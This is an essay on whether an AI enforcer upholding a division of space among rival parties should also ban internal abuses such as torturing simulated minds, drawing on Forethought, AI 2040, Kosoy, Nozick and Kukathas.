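# Should an AI that enforces a division of the cosmos also police what happens inside each share?

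## The settlement, its enforcer and the dispute over internal conduct

A cosmic settlement is an agreement that divides the resources of space among parties with different values. Writers on the long-term future take the idea seriously because advanced AI could make other stars reachable, and the groups that reach them first may disagree about how to use them. Each person or group that signs the agreement is a party and receives a territory, which is a share of space, matter and computing power. An AI called the enforcer, which may be a single system or many copies, upholds the division.

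Suppose two parties hold separate galaxies on these terms. The first uses part of its galaxy to simulate people in order to punish them. It sends nothing to the second party's galaxy, takes nothing from it and breaks no promise to the second party. The second party finds out and is appalled, and the question is whether the enforcer should act.

The simulated people are digital minds, which run on a computer and may be able to suffer. They are also created minds, since the first party brought them into being inside its territory after the signing, and they never had a chance to agree to anything. The second party has a nosy preference, which is a preference about what happens in someone else's territory. An enforcer could step in for the sake of the simulated people or for the sake of the appalled neighbour. These grounds do not always coincide, since a neighbour may detest a harmless religion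 or not care about a torture chamber.

### Why rivals might divide space

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes one such division in detail. The scenario is meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. An epilogue and a supplement on space governance describe what happens in space afterwards. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a contributor to the scenario, the team kept this material out of the main text because it worried that Washington policymakers would balk at reading about which kind of auction to use for allocating galaxies.

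According to the same essay, a basic reason to expect a deal is that powerful AI would create a surplus large enough to satisfy everyone. Countries would give their AI systems different values, or let companies and individuals choose them, and the systems would bargain with one another over the resulting conflicts. Parties that cannot agree on one use for the universe can divide it.

The size of a share would matter a great deal. The critical essay *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality* describes the epilogue as one in which people receive claims to galaxies that they may sell, and some end up buying other people's claims. The critic objects to the sales because a thousand galaxies hold roughly a thousand times as much usable energy as one. Luxuries lose their appeal quickly, but on this account extra energy keeps adding years of life and thought, almost in proportion.

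Whether a party signs depends on its fallback, which is what it gets if the talks fail (the "disagreement point" in bargaining theory). If the fallback is a scramble in which each side burns up the energy of stars to launch faster probes than its rivals, most parties might prefer an agreed division. But the fallback in space is unclear. A reader commenting on *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a proposal for a peacekeeping superintelligence on Earth, points out that war is today's last resort, and that once an enforcer bans war, a great deal depends on what replaces it. On Earth, existing property rights without war might serve as the fallback, but nobody has existing property rights in Andromeda.

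Parties may also sign too early. *carving up the future* recounts how Spain and Portugal partitioned the Americas within 15 months of Columbus's return in March 1493, with no maps and no consensus that he had found a new continent. The essay warns that a similar rush to divide space could lead to lock-in, where nobody can change a rule or value any longer. For this reason, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* would have the AI block premature claims to space. It gives the example of an imaginary treaty of 1700 in which England gives the other great powers its claims in Canada in exchange for the Milky Way. The signatories would not have understood what they were trading, and they would not have represented the people who came later. Created minds would likewise be unrepresented in a settlement signed before they existed.

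### Why the enforcer has to be on the spot

The research organisation Forethought published the most detailed design for an enforcer so far, *A nightwatchman on every probe*, in August 2026. Ordinary governments deter crime by punishing it afterwards, and the paper starts from the problem that this method fails over cosmic distances. News of an aggressor conquering an occupied galaxy travels no faster than light, so nearby galaxies may need millions of years to hear of it and prepare a response. A fleet then needs at least as long again to arrive. It is also unclear who should send the fleet, since the expedition would take substantial resources and each neighbour would rather look to its own defences. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that historical empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the sailing time from England to Australia in the nineteenth century.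 A delay of two million years is about eight million times longer.

Distance may also protect wrongdoers. If space favours the defender, so that a star system can hold off almost any attacker, its inhabitants can live without much fear of conquest, but outsiders also can't stop what they do at home. The second party in the opening case might be unable to rescue the simulated people even if it were willing to go to war. Forethought concludes that enforcement must already be present in every inhabited system and must stop violations before they happen.

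### How the nightwatchman works

The design grew out of a passing suggestion in the space governance supplement to *AI 2040* that every probe bound for another star might carry a "nightwatchman ASI" (artificial superintelligence) to stop the colony from sending out its own probes to seize what belongs to others. Forethought quotes the suggestion and keeps the name, but gives the nightwatchman a larger job and works out how it would operate. It does not claim the idea is new, and credits Avi Parrack, among others, with similar thoughts.

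Under the proposal, no capable probe leaves the solar system until people have settled the nightwatchman's design and rules, preferably once science is complete enough for them to know which dangers to guard against. Every probe that leaves after that carries a copy. Forethought grants that this is slightly stricter than necessary, because a very slow probe, or one that cannot replicate itself, threatens nobody. The copy matters on a probe that could win a race for territory or is advanced enough to set off a galactic-scale catastrophe. But nobody yet knows where that threshold lies, and a nightwatchman that sets out late might never catch a rogue colony, or might reach it when it is already too strong.

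On arrival, the copy makes sure that it remains the strongest force in the colony. Forethought calls this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead that no opponent can overcome. To keep that lead, the nightwatchman may have to monitor industrial build-up and the creation of new superintelligences. Each new superintelligence must either share the nightwatchman's aims or lack the means to interfere with it. The nightwatchman also stops any probe from leaving the system without a copy on board or in breach of the rules against wasteful racing. If the solar system launches only probes that carry a nightwatchman, and every colony with a nightwatchman does the same, then every colony descended from Earth has one.

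Inside the colony, the nightwatchman prevents whatever the rules prohibit. Forethought expects this to require audits of computing and other resources by the nightwatchman or a trusted delegate, because an observer outside the system cannot check compliance. In Forethought's example, Earl, on Earth, agrees to devote resources to hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. In return, Andy, in the Andromeda galaxy, agrees to run copies of Earl. The two kinds of computation probably look much alike from space, so Earl cannot tell whether Andy is keeping the bargain. Even if word of cheating arrives two million years later, Earl will already have supplied hedonium for two million years without getting what he was promised.

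The design addresses this with an optional service. Parties to an agreement across star systems can name the nightwatchman as its monitor and enforcer, and the local copy then makes each side comply. The nightwatchman might also collect taxes for public goods such as scientific research or defence against aliens, though Forethought qualifies this function with a "maybe".

After launch, copies accept rule changes from legitimate authorities, for instance when everyone votes to add a prohibition or somebody discovers a new way to destroy the universe. But updates can't travel faster than light, and as the universe expands, the most distant settlements will stop receiving messages from the centre. The rules a probe carries at launch therefore matter a great deal.

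Forethought asks for all of this to be 100 per cent reliable. It explains in a note that this means the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one. If *N* star systems each fail with probability *p*, the expected number of failures is *N* × *p*, so *p* must be far smaller than 1/*N*. Forethought writes of billions of galaxies with millions of star systems in each, which makes *N* at least 10<sup>15</sup> and requires *p* to be well below one in a thousand trillion. Forethought concedes that perfect reliability is out of reach today, and places its hopes in backups, error correction and formally verified software, which comes with a mathematical proof that it meets its specification.

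### A ladder of mandates

Forethought leaves open how people would decide on the prohibitions, and describes the nightwatchman as a platform that could support many systems of government. So the same copy of it on the same probe could work under very different instructions, which can be arranged on a scale.

| Mandate | What the enforcer does | Who bears the harm if it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
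| Borders | Stops attacks on other territories and seizures of their resources | Other parties |
| Dangers to everyone | Stops acts in one territory that could destroy the rest | Everyone within reach |
| Contracts | Holds parties to promises they chose to make | The party that received the promise |
| Bans on the worst treatment | Stops torture, slavery or suffering on a vast scale | Minds inside the territory |
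| Rights for the minds inside | Upholds wider entitlements, such as a right to leave | Minds inside the territory |

The standard example of a danger to everyone is false vacuum decay. Empty space may not be in its most stable state, and a violent enough event might tip a small region into a more stable one. The change would spread as a bubble at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that a civilisation with fully mature technology could trigger this deliberately.

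An experiment of that kind could take place wholly inside one territory, but its victims would live everywhere. An enforcer that intervenes in the territory to shut it down is protecting people outside, so it stays within a boundaries-only mandate, which is a mandate to stop only harm that crosses from one territory into another. Whether the mandate applies depends on where the victims are, regardless of where the conduct takes place. Internal protection is any rule the enforcer applies to conduct whose victims are all inside the territory.

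Contracts complicate this line, because a party can make promises about what it does inside its own share. If the first party had promised the second, in exchange for something, never to punish simulated people, the enforcer could enforce that promise. But the second party would still be the one wronged by a breach, and it could release the first from the promise at any time, whatever the simulated people wanted.

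Existing proposals combine the mandates differently. The sentence from the *AI 2040* supplement concerns only borders. Forethought would have the nightwatchman protect property rights, prevent the destruction of the universe, enforce contracts on request and enforce a ban on creating astronomical suffering. The ban is internal protection, and Forethought includes it because of suffering risk (s-risk), the risk of suffering on a scale far beyond any so far. The list of outcomes to rule out in *carving up the future* has no such threshold, and it includes forcing someone to live forever and designing minds to lie about whether they are suffering.

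The "Universal Rights" in the *AI 2040* epilogue may extend further still. Replying to readers of *contra ai 2040 on permanent inequality*, its author suggests that forcing one's offspring to share one's aims could violate them, even if no torture is involved.

### Where the dispute begins

The word "nightwatchman" does not settle how much an enforcer should police. It comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea of a minimal state, and accounts of that state differ over what it protects. Forethought lists the enforcement of contracts, the protection of property and defence against outside aggressors. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, the minimal state protects people from violations of their rights, such as violence and theft, and preserves its own monopoly on force. A nightwatchman that protects only the parties to the settlement would have no role in policing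 the first party's simulations, but one that protects every person would also have to protect the simulated people, if they are persons.

The proposal for Earth is ambiguous in the same way. Its AI would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the construction of rival superintelligences, but leave one-off murders to national authorities. Yet it would also prevent genocide, which a government can commit entirely within its own borders. The mandate, which its author sums up as keeping the peace, therefore includes some protection for people inside a state, with a high threshold for intervention.

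Extortion also blurs the line between a party's internal conduct and its conduct toward others. The same AI would stop the United States from threatening to draw pictures of Muhammad to make Muslim countries sign a deal. The drawings would trouble those countries only through a nosy preference, but the threat crosses a border. Similarly, if the first party punished its simulated people to extract concessions from the second, even an enforcer that guards only boundaries might have grounds to act.

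The opening case involves no threat, contract or danger to the rest of the universe, so an enforcer that polices only borders and common dangers would leave the first party alone. So would one that also enforces contracts. An enforcer that bans the worst treatment would intervene if the punishment amounts to torture, although under Forethought's wording it might have to wait until the number of victims is astronomical. One that upholds the rights of the minds inside each share might have had to act before the punishment started, when the first party created people for a purpose they had no chance to refuse.

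## The case for enforcing boundaries only

People who want the AI to enforce only boundaries can regard the first party's punishment of simulated people as monstrous and still oppose any power to prevent it, because they fear what else the holders of that power would forbid. They may also doubt that parties with very different values would agree to broader enforcement.

### A private utopia for each person

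One of the most direct discussions of the idea took place in 2021, in the comments under *Morality is Scary*, an essay by Wei Dai, who writes about AI safety and decision theory. Dai worried about what would happen if alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend, succeeded. Dai thought that few people besides moral philosophers suspect they are confused about morality and want to reason their way to better values, though many researchers seemed to assume this of people in general. Drawing on Will Storr's book *The Status Game*, Dai suggested that most people use displays of virtue to gain status in a group. Part of Dai was more afraid of many futures with aligned AI than of a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that wipes out life to make paperclips.

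Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied with a lower bound on how well things could go if people's values were combined in a reasonable way. The AI would build a private utopia for each person, as isolated from the others as that person wanted. People who agreed on a common utopia could share one, and the AI could create any number of people to live in each utopia. Kosoy expected most people to lose little under this arrangement because, in her view, they don't care much about what happens far away from them, even if they say they do.

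Dai asked what would stop people from simulating their enemies to punish them, or from "simulating a bunch of low status people to lord over". Kosoy answered that nobody could simulate a person who already existed without that person's consent, but that people could still create low-status people to rule. She conceded that this can be bad but said she still preferred it to paperclips, assuming she had her own private utopia. Under her answer, the enforcer in the opening case would stop the first party if it had copied the simulated people from people alive at the signing, but not if it had invented them.

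Dai didn't see why a bargain would produce even that protection if a large block of people wanted to simulate and punish one hated person and hardly anyone else objected. Kosoy responded with a two-stage bargaining procedure that sets nosy preferences aside when determining what each person can count on. Another commenter pointed out that somebody might want an experience that contains another person's suffering in every detail, so that the copy exists inside the first person's own mind. Kosoy was cautiously optimistic that a theory still under development could solve this problem. But even her single exception would require the enforcer to inspect what people simulate, and perhaps what they imagine.

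Dai also complained about waste. Dai roughly guessed that Kosoy's lower bound lies midway between paperclips and a real utopia on a logarithmic scale, which is close to nothing on a linear one. If paperclips scored 1 and utopia 10<sup>40</sup>, the logarithmic midpoint would be 10<sup>20</sup>, or one part in a hundred billion billion of the utopia. Kosoy replied that she is not a utilitarian (someone who wants the greatest possible total of wellbeing), that almost nobody is, and that disappointing an imaginary utilitarian bothered her about as much as disappointing the paperclip maximizer.

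The comparison with extinction can't settle how far a mandate should go, because an enforcer that also banned torture would also be preferable to extinction. Kosoy's personal utopia would rule out true death, eternal torture and the permanent crippling of anyone's mind. She needs further arguments to justify not imposing those limits on other people's territories. Political philosophers had already worked out some of these arguments for life on Earth.

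### A framework for utopias

The third part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (Nozick, 1974) begins with a thought experiment. You imagine a world, and its inhabitants come into being. Each of them may stay or leave for a world they imagine, where everyone has the same right. Nozick calls a world an "association" if all its inhabitants may leave, and an "east-berlin" if some may not. No tyrant can hold an association together, because his subjects could leave for the same world without him and be better off. More generally, an association is stable only if no smaller group of its inhabitants could all do better by seceding together.

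The nearest thing to this in the actual world is a wide range of communities that people can join, reshape or leave. Nozick calls this arrangement "the framework" and equates it with the minimal state. The communities don't have to be free internally. They may restrict books and sexual behaviour, or require members to share income for as long as they stay. By joining, people can accept restrictions that a state has no right to impose on everyone.

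Nozick does allow some interference. A central authority would stop communities from invading each other or seizing each other's people and assets, and would settle disputes that they can't settle peacefully. It would also enforce each individual's right to leave, though he admits that this is hard when someone leaves behind debts, family obligations or an unserved punishment. He also thinks children must somehow learn what other ways of life exist, even if their community objects. He would let an adult sell himself into slavery, but wouldn't let anyone make that choice for another person.

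An enforcer that guarantees the right to leave would sometimes reach inside a territory to let somebody out, so that right is a form of internal protection. Nozick's later work also supports internal protection. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, he wrote in 2001 that any society may make only an "ethics of respect" mandatory, which consists of negative rights, meaning rights against certain kinds of treatment by others. The strict boundaries-only mandate is therefore narrower than the minimal state from which the nightwatchman takes its name.

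### The liberal archipelago

In *The liberal archipelago*, the political theorist Chandran Kukathas (2003) makes freedom of association the fundamental principle of a free society. In *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, Norton (2021) explains the metaphor, in which liberal society is the sea and associations are islands that set their own rules and enforce them on their members. Members who won't comply leave or face exclusion. Most liberals consider the freedom to associate and to leave necessary, but Kukathas is unusual in also considering it sufficient.

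*The Inviolable Conscience*, a Mises Institute review of the book, describes how Kukathas handles the case of a religious group that confines women to the home. He argues that a state that ended the practice would force those who believe in it to act against their consciences, while women who reject it are not forced to act against theirs as long as they are free to leave.

Two years earlier, Kukathas (2001) had taken a harder line in *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?*, which imagines two societies that both condemn aggression. In one of them, the Federation of Liberty, nobody may attack a group that leaves outsiders alone, even if it enslaves some of its members and stops them from leaving. Outsiders may broadcast news of a freer life, but can't insist that the group let the signal through. People who escape may find sanctuary, and nobody has to send them back. Kukathas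 considers letting victims appoint agents to use force on their behalf, but rescuers still couldn't demand to search a group's premises for people who want to be rescued.

In the Union of Liberty, by contrast, everyone keeps the freedoms they have not personally given up, and outsiders may intervene to protect those freedoms. Somebody must then decide what liberty means for everyone, so the Union needs a court with final authority, and the most powerful groups will probably capture it. Kukathas finds neither society attractive and sees no third option. He judges the Federation "arguably preferable" because it does not entrench a final power.

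| Position | What others may stop | What they must tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Kosoy's private utopias | Copying an existing person without consent | Rule over newly created people |
| Nozick's framework | Invasion, seizure of people or assets, refusal to let someone leave | Illiberal rules for people who joined |
| Kukathas's Federation | Attacks on outsiders, and perhaps abuse whose victim appoints a rescuer | Slavery and blocked exits where no victim can ask for help |
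| Kukathas's archipelago | Apparently, denial of exit | Illiberal rules for people free to leave |

A simulated prisoner would be worse off than a slave in the Federation. Whoever runs the simulation controls every signal that enters or leaves it, so the prisoner can't hear a broadcast, flee across the border or appoint a rescuer. Kukathas also wants no authority in the Federation to be pre-eminent, whereas Forethought's nightwatchman has to be the strongest force in every colony, even if a boundaries-only mandate restricts what it may do.

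### Terms that most parties could accept

People with incompatible ideals can support Nozick's framework. Those he calls existential utopians want their kind of community to exist somewhere, and missionary utopians hope to persuade everyone to join theirs but won't use force. Both can accept the framework. Only imperialistic utopians, who would force everyone into one pattern, have reason to refuse. Kosoy likewise wanted terms that the vast majority of people and the key stakeholders could accept. The terms had to be much better than a universe turned into paperclips, and good enough that nobody would start a war or an AI race to get better ones.

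This is a good argument against a party that wants to impose its religion on every galaxy. It is weaker against a party that asks only for a ban on torture, since such a ban leaves room for monks, hedonists and almost everyone else. That party isn't an imperialist in Nozick's sense, because it isn't trying to impose a single kind of community. It might refuse to sign a settlement without the ban, just as a party that wants to torture might refuse to sign one that includes it.

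Kosoy's proposal would not be acceptable to everyone either, because it would override the people most opposed to suffering. The other commenter worried that it might filter out altruists who would rather see the talks fail, and everyone die, than accept a future with vast suffering. Kosoy was willing to discount the preferences of negative utilitarians, who put reducing suffering above everything else, if they really held to that position. She thought there were few of them.

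### A power over you is a power over me

Kosoy's best argument is that other people could also use a power to forbid distant conduct. Suppose the enforcer bans anything that enough outsiders find intolerable. Kosoy asked what would happen if a majority were disgusted by gay sex and wanted it to happen nowhere. The enforcer that could free the simulated people would then also ban gay sex in every galaxy. Kosoy would rather accept distant conduct she disapproves of than let other people control her own life.

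Policing inside the shares would give each party some control over its neighbours and give its neighbours the same control over it. A party that cares more about its own territory than about theirs, and can't be sure of always being in the majority, should reject that exchange. A principle from Nozick supports the same conclusion. He writes that knowing nonconformists exist may make somebody very unhappy, but it does not harm them or violate their rights.

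But not every party faces the same odds. Slate Star Codex's *Cooperation Un-Veiled* (2014) raises this problem for contractualism, the attempt to derive morality from an agreement that even selfish people would sign. A king can oppress many people and almost nobody can oppress him, so he has little reason to sign. Similarly, a party that expects always to be in the majority would risk little by granting the power to forbid. Symmetry also gives the first party no reason to spare its simulated people, who will never have power over it.

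The argument also concerns bans that rest on outsiders' disgust, whereas a ban on torture can rest on the harm to its victims. Nozick draws this distinction himself. He imagines that only some men are potential rapists and only women are potential victims. A law against rape would then restrict one sex and protect the other, but it would be absurd to call it biased, because its justification doesn't depend on whom it benefits. An enforcer could likewise ban torture everywhere without gaining any authority over gay sex.

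The reply, on Kukathas's reasoning, is that somebody still has to interpret the ban. A majority that wanted to suppress gay sex might describe it as harmful to its participants, and whoever controlled the final interpretation could agree. Nozick adds that a state with few powers is the least attractive one to seize. The symmetry argument is therefore strongest against a power that outsiders could widen later, and much weaker against a narrow rule whose meaning the parties fix before they sign, if they can find one.

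### Not knowing which way of life is best

Moral uncertainty is a separate reason for restraint. Nozick argues that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, nobody could discover it just by thinking. He compares the attempt to cavemen planning the best possible society for all time. A "design device," in his terms, produces a single plan this way, while a "filter device" starts with many candidates and eliminates the failures. In Nozick's framework, people do the filtering by trying out communities and leaving those they dislike. Under a cosmic settlement, people could run such trials across billions of galaxies, but an enforcer with one detailed moral code would end them.

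Nozick also doubts that anyone could program a filter in advance to reject everything it should and nothing else. People often recognise an exception to a rule only when they meet it. This is a serious problem for an enforcer because its most distant copies will eventually stop receiving corrections.

But the filter works only if people can leave. If the first party's simulated people can't, the filter won't eliminate the arrangement that makes them miserable. Goldstein and Salib identify a related condition for moral progress in *Liberalism Forever*, a defence of markets and democracy for the far future. A group that cuts itself off to avoid unwelcome moral truths can hold out in the long run only if isolation doesn't put it at a competitive disadvantage. An enforcer that guaranteed every border would remove much of that disadvantage, since a party that refused to listen to anyone would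 still keep its galaxy.

People who are unsure what the best life is can still be confident about what the worst is. Nozick favours filters, which reject whatever violates specific conditions, partly because they let people with limited knowledge use what they do know. One of those conditions could be the absence of torture.

Dai went further and treated moral uncertainty as a reason to worry about private utopias. Dai wanted a future that would not be a huge disappointment if something close to utilitarianism turned out to be right. A third commenter suggested that people could start with poor private utopias and improve them over time with the help of a superintelligent AI. Dai answered that some people who asked the AI to make them more moral would partly mean that they wanted fewer doubts about their current beliefs. If the enforcer leaves such people to correct themselves, they may never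 do so.

### Leaving people to govern themselves

Respect for self-government would give outsiders a reason not to intervene even when they know they are right. Kukathas wants people to settle disagreements by persuasion and to let dissenters go their own way. Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which some planets govern themselves with little outside input, under layers of federal rules that grow weaker as they cover more territory. Their scheme reflects the same suspicion of distant rulers, but it goes beyond enforcing boundaries because they also expect rights to protect minorities.

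Liberals disagree about how far this respect extends, as *Value Pluralism, Autonomy and Toleration* describes. Some think the state should intervene when a way of life limits women's education and careers or discriminates against gay people. Others tend to think there is no wrong for the state to correct as long as people can leave.

In a territory with one signatory and a billion created minds, non-interference would protect one person's rule over a billion others, which is hard to call self-government. Kukathas himself holds that only individuals have rights and that a group has no right even to keep its members in, although he still forbids outsiders to remove them by force. Nozick observes that it is more reasonable to tell people not to join a community they dislike than to tell them to leave one, but created minds never had the chance not to join. He also raises the objection that America's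 existence did not make the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate. By the same reasoning, a pleasant galaxy nearby would not excuse a cruel one.

Some territories would pass this test easily. If a million adults move to a galaxy to live as monks, knowing the rules and free to leave, an outsider who finds their discipline harsh has no good claim to interfere. Their children would be a harder case, and minds the monks design to be obedient would be harder still.

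### Minds that never signed

The main objection to a boundaries-only mandate is that it treats the parties' consent as if it covered everyone. A defender can reply that nobody consents to being born. Kukathas notes that parents routinely restrict their children's liberty, usually without asking, and restrict the youngest most. A rule against every arrangement that its members never accepted would abolish the family. But an enforcer could forbid torture without forbidding parenthood, so the reply shows only that the lack of consent can't be the whole objection.

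Kosoy replied that the bargain should count only the people alive when the AI launches, because the AI can reliably identify only them and the launch needs only their agreement. If those people want future minds to fare well, the bargain already takes that wish into account as part of their preferences.

On this account, created minds get only as much protection as existing people are willing to bargain for. If most parties would give up part of their own shares to end the punishment in the first party's galaxy, they might offer enough to make the first party stop. If only a handful cared, the punishment would probably continue. The simulated people's own wishes would not count in either case. The second case is more likely if Kosoy is right about human nature. She believes private utopias satisfy nearly everyone because most people care little about what happens far away, and such people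 would also give up little to protect strangers in someone else's galaxy. Dai had already pointed out that people's concern for others has not prevented atrocities when it was weak enough compared with their other values.

The other commenter asked what would happen if 90 per cent of people wanted to give future minds a say in later rounds of bargaining and 10 per cent refused to give up any of their power. After enough rounds, the 10 per cent would hold almost all the power. Kosoy answered that the bargain happens only once, so the 10 per cent would keep their 10 per cent forever, which she considered acceptable in exchange for their agreement. The commenter then dropped the point about repeated rounds. The arrangement looks worse to a mind created inside that share, because a tenth of the reachable universe could include hundreds of millions of galaxies, and the people who refused to share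 power might be the most likely to want subjects.

Nozick ran into a version of the same problem in his thought experiment, where you could imagine people who want above all to live in exactly the world you made for them, even though they are abject slaves in it. They would have the right to leave but would never use it. Nozick rules out such cases by stipulating that nobody may imagine a world in a way that guarantees, by logic or by any cause they know of, that its inhabitants will most want to stay. He had less need to worry about this on Earth since, as he notes, we can't create all the people whose existence we desire, but a party with a galaxy full of computers might come close. To make the right to leave meaningful there, somebody would have to check how the party had designed its people's wishes, and an enforcer that guards only borders could not act on what the check found.

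## The case for forbidding torture and slavery everywhere

People who want a short list of universal bans can accept most of the argument for boundaries. They can agree that a party may fill its galaxy with monasteries, casinos or war games among volunteers, and still hold that no party should be free to torture or enslave anyone. Each territory would govern itself in everything the bans don't cover.

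### How existing proposals word the ban

Under the heading "Speculative Analysis", AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a plan for governing space that would forbid slavery and torture in every galaxy, whoever owns it. *AI 2040* says the wording of these rules needs refinement. Advanced AI might have to think hard about what the rules should cover, including what makes an experience bad and whether a painful experience is acceptable when a very good life depends on it.

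Forethought's universal code would forbid "creating astronomical suffering", meaning suffering many orders of magnitude worse than factory farming. If this threshold applies to each territory separately, the total suffering allowed could still be very large. A billion territories with a thousand tortured prisoners each would hold a trillion victims, yet no single territory would come near the scale of factory farming, which kills tens of billions of animals a year.

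*The ELYSIUM Proposal* (Roko, 2024) would give every human a separate utopia and an AI "Advocate" to represent that person's interests. People could have almost anything they liked there, subject to baseline rules such as "no unwanted torture, even if the torturer enjoys it" and rules against using a utopia as a weapon. Negotiators with AI assistance might work out the rest when they set up the system. The word "unwanted" makes an exception for masochists. Under the second half of the rule, a torturer's pleasure could never justify the act, whereas under Kosoy's private utopias the victim's protection depends on how much the existing parties care.

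### A thousand failures in a billion territories

Forethought argues that without an enforcer some atrocity is "a statistical inevitability". Each star system may have only a tiny chance of going badly wrong, but there are a great many of them, and their cultures will slowly drift from those of their founders. Forethought makes an exception for disasters such as vacuum decay, which may be physically impossible, but that exception doesn't cover suffering, because people already know how to cause it.

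Suppose a settlement creates a billion territories, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of becoming a place of mass torture. The expected number of such places is 1,000. The chance that there are none is (1 − 10<sup>−6</sup>)<sup>1,000,000,000</sup>, or about *e*<sup>−1000</sup>, which is a decimal point followed by more than 430 zeros. If each territory were a hundred times safer, the expected number would still be about ten, and the chance of having none would be about one in 22,000.

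Atrocity can also be deliberate, as when the first party in the opening case punishes its simulated people. If ten billion people each received an equal share of space, and one in a million wanted to use it for torture, 10,000 people would have the means. To find out how common such people are, a comment under Forethought's article suggests that the authorities raise everyone's resources tenfold, look at what went wrong, and then raise them again, rather than hand out the universe at once. With billions of people taking part, even a one-in-a-million tendency should show up thousands of times before anyone left the solar system, unless people hid it until they were out of reach.

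### When territories fail together

Atrocities are inevitable only if the territories fail independently. If they fail together, the expected number is still 1,000, but the chance of having none is much higher.

| How the failures are linked | Expected number of bad territories | Chance that there are none | Bad territories if anything goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each territory fails on its own | 1,000 | Practically zero | About 1,000 |
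| A thousand blocs of a million territories, each bloc failing as one | 1,000 | 99.9 per cent | Usually a million |
| All territories fail as one | 1,000 | 99.9999 per cent | A billion |

Forethought describes suffering risks as "fairly independent" from one galaxy or star system to the next. Distance makes this plausible in the very long run, but every territory would descend from the same planet, and many might start with the same few AI systems and ideologies. A cruel religion that was popular at launch could reach millions of galaxies with the first probes. Uncertainty about the true rate has a similar effect. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in a million, the expected number of atrocities is again 1,000, but the chance of none is about 50 per cent.

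Someone who cares only about the expected total of good and bad across the universe should be indifferent between the rows of the table. Someone who above all wants no torture galaxy ever to exist should prefer the last row, and someone who fears the worst case should prefer the first. So the claim of inevitability and the assumption of independence both matter most to people who think even one such galaxy is intolerable.

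A universal ban could link failures that would otherwise be separate. Forethought warns that if all nightwatchmen were identical, a single bug would endanger every colony. It suggests using different designs that enforce the same policy, though each extra design could have a flaw of its own.

### How much the suffering would have to count

The thousand bad territories would hold only a millionth of the resources. Adding more territories wouldn't change this, because the good ones would multiply as fast as the bad. Let *p* be the share of resources in bad territories, and let *w* be how many times as much a unit of resources spent on torture counts as a unit spent well. The good is then 1 − *p* and the bad is *p* × *w*, so the bad outweighs the good only if *w* is greater than (1 − *p*)/*p*. If *p* is one in a million, the suffering has to count about a million times as much per unit of resources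 to outweigh everything good elsewhere.

Some of that factor could come from how the territories use their resources. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, an essay by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, introduces the "super-beneficiary", a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. If such minds are possible, then minds that suffer just as efficiently may be possible too. A torturer might fill a whole territory with them while the neighbours use their own for ordinary lives, art and wilderness. The torturer's territory might then produce 10,000 times as much feeling per unit of energy, and moral weight would have to supply only a further factor of 100. But this effect would disappear if as many neighbours devoted their territories to producing happiness just as efficiently.

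The rest has to come from ethics. In *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), the philosopher Toby Ord sorts the views that give priority to suffering by how much happiness it takes to make up for it. A classical utilitarian gives equally intense happiness and suffering equal weight, and so rejects a weight of a million. A weak negative utilitarian gives suffering a greater but finite weight, which would have to be extraordinarily high to reach a million. On a "lexical threshold" view, there is an amount of suffering that no amount of happiness can outweigh, so a weight of a million is far too low.

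Several suffering-focused writers hold something close to this last view, at least about torture. Lukas Gloor's *The Case for Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2016) appeals to the intuition that nothing can counterbalance torture-level suffering. Magnus Vinding, in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (2020), puts preventing extreme suffering ahead of creating happiness. Karl Popper, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), objected to weighing one person's pain against another's pleasure.

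Gloor also offers a less absolute argument for weighting suffering heavily, which is that other values may have diminishing returns while suffering does not. Suppose that each tenfold increase in the number of good territories adds only as much value as the first good territory did. A billion good territories then count for ten, while a thousand bad ones, each as bad as the first good one was good, count for minus a thousand. This result doesn't require a special exchange rate between suffering and other values. But it is hard to explain why happy people in the billionth galaxy should matter less than happy people in the first, when their lives are just as good for them.

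The lexical view might also imply that the best policy is never to settle space, because no enforcer is perfect and, on this view, one torture galaxy outweighs everything else. Its holders may not want to accept that conclusion.

Supporters of a ban need to show only that it prevents more harm than it causes, even if the suffering doesn't outweigh the good in the rest of the universe. At equal weights, a ban that worked would prevent a thousand territories of torture, a harm equal to a millionth of all the good in the universe. But if adding the ban creates a chance *q* of making the whole settlement worthless, it is worth having only if *q* is smaller than *p* × *w*. That means *q* must be below one in a million at equal weights, and below one in a thousand at a weight of a thousand.

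Giving suffering more weight can't justify the ban if the wrecked settlement would itself be full of torture, because the extra weight applies to both outcomes. The ban is then justified only if *q* is lower than *p*, however much suffering matters. A suffering-focused party therefore has as much reason as anyone to worry about an enforcer that goes wrong.

### What a group may do to its members

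A defender of individual rights would object to these sums. The people whom the first party punishes have a complaint against it, and the happiness of a billion other galaxies does not make that complaint less valid. A ban would leave that happiness intact and remove only the first party's freedom to punish, so the victims' claim has to outweigh only that freedom. On this view, a ban is justified even if there is just one victim in the universe.

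Political philosophers have debated a version of this question for decades, usually about religious and cultural minorities. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1999), Susan Moller Okin criticises defenders of group rights for treating cultures as if their members all had the same interests, and for paying too little attention to the home, where much of the control over women takes place. One of her examples is France in the 1980s, where the government quietly let immigrant men bring in several wives. When reporters eventually interviewed the wives, the women called polygamy barely tolerable in the African countries they came from and unbearable in crowded French flats.

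Okin concludes that negotiations over group rights must fully include women, particularly young women, because older women often help maintain the customs. A cosmic settlement would badly violate this rule, because most of a territory's inhabitants won't exist yet when it is signed, and the person who signs for the territory may be the one they need protection from.

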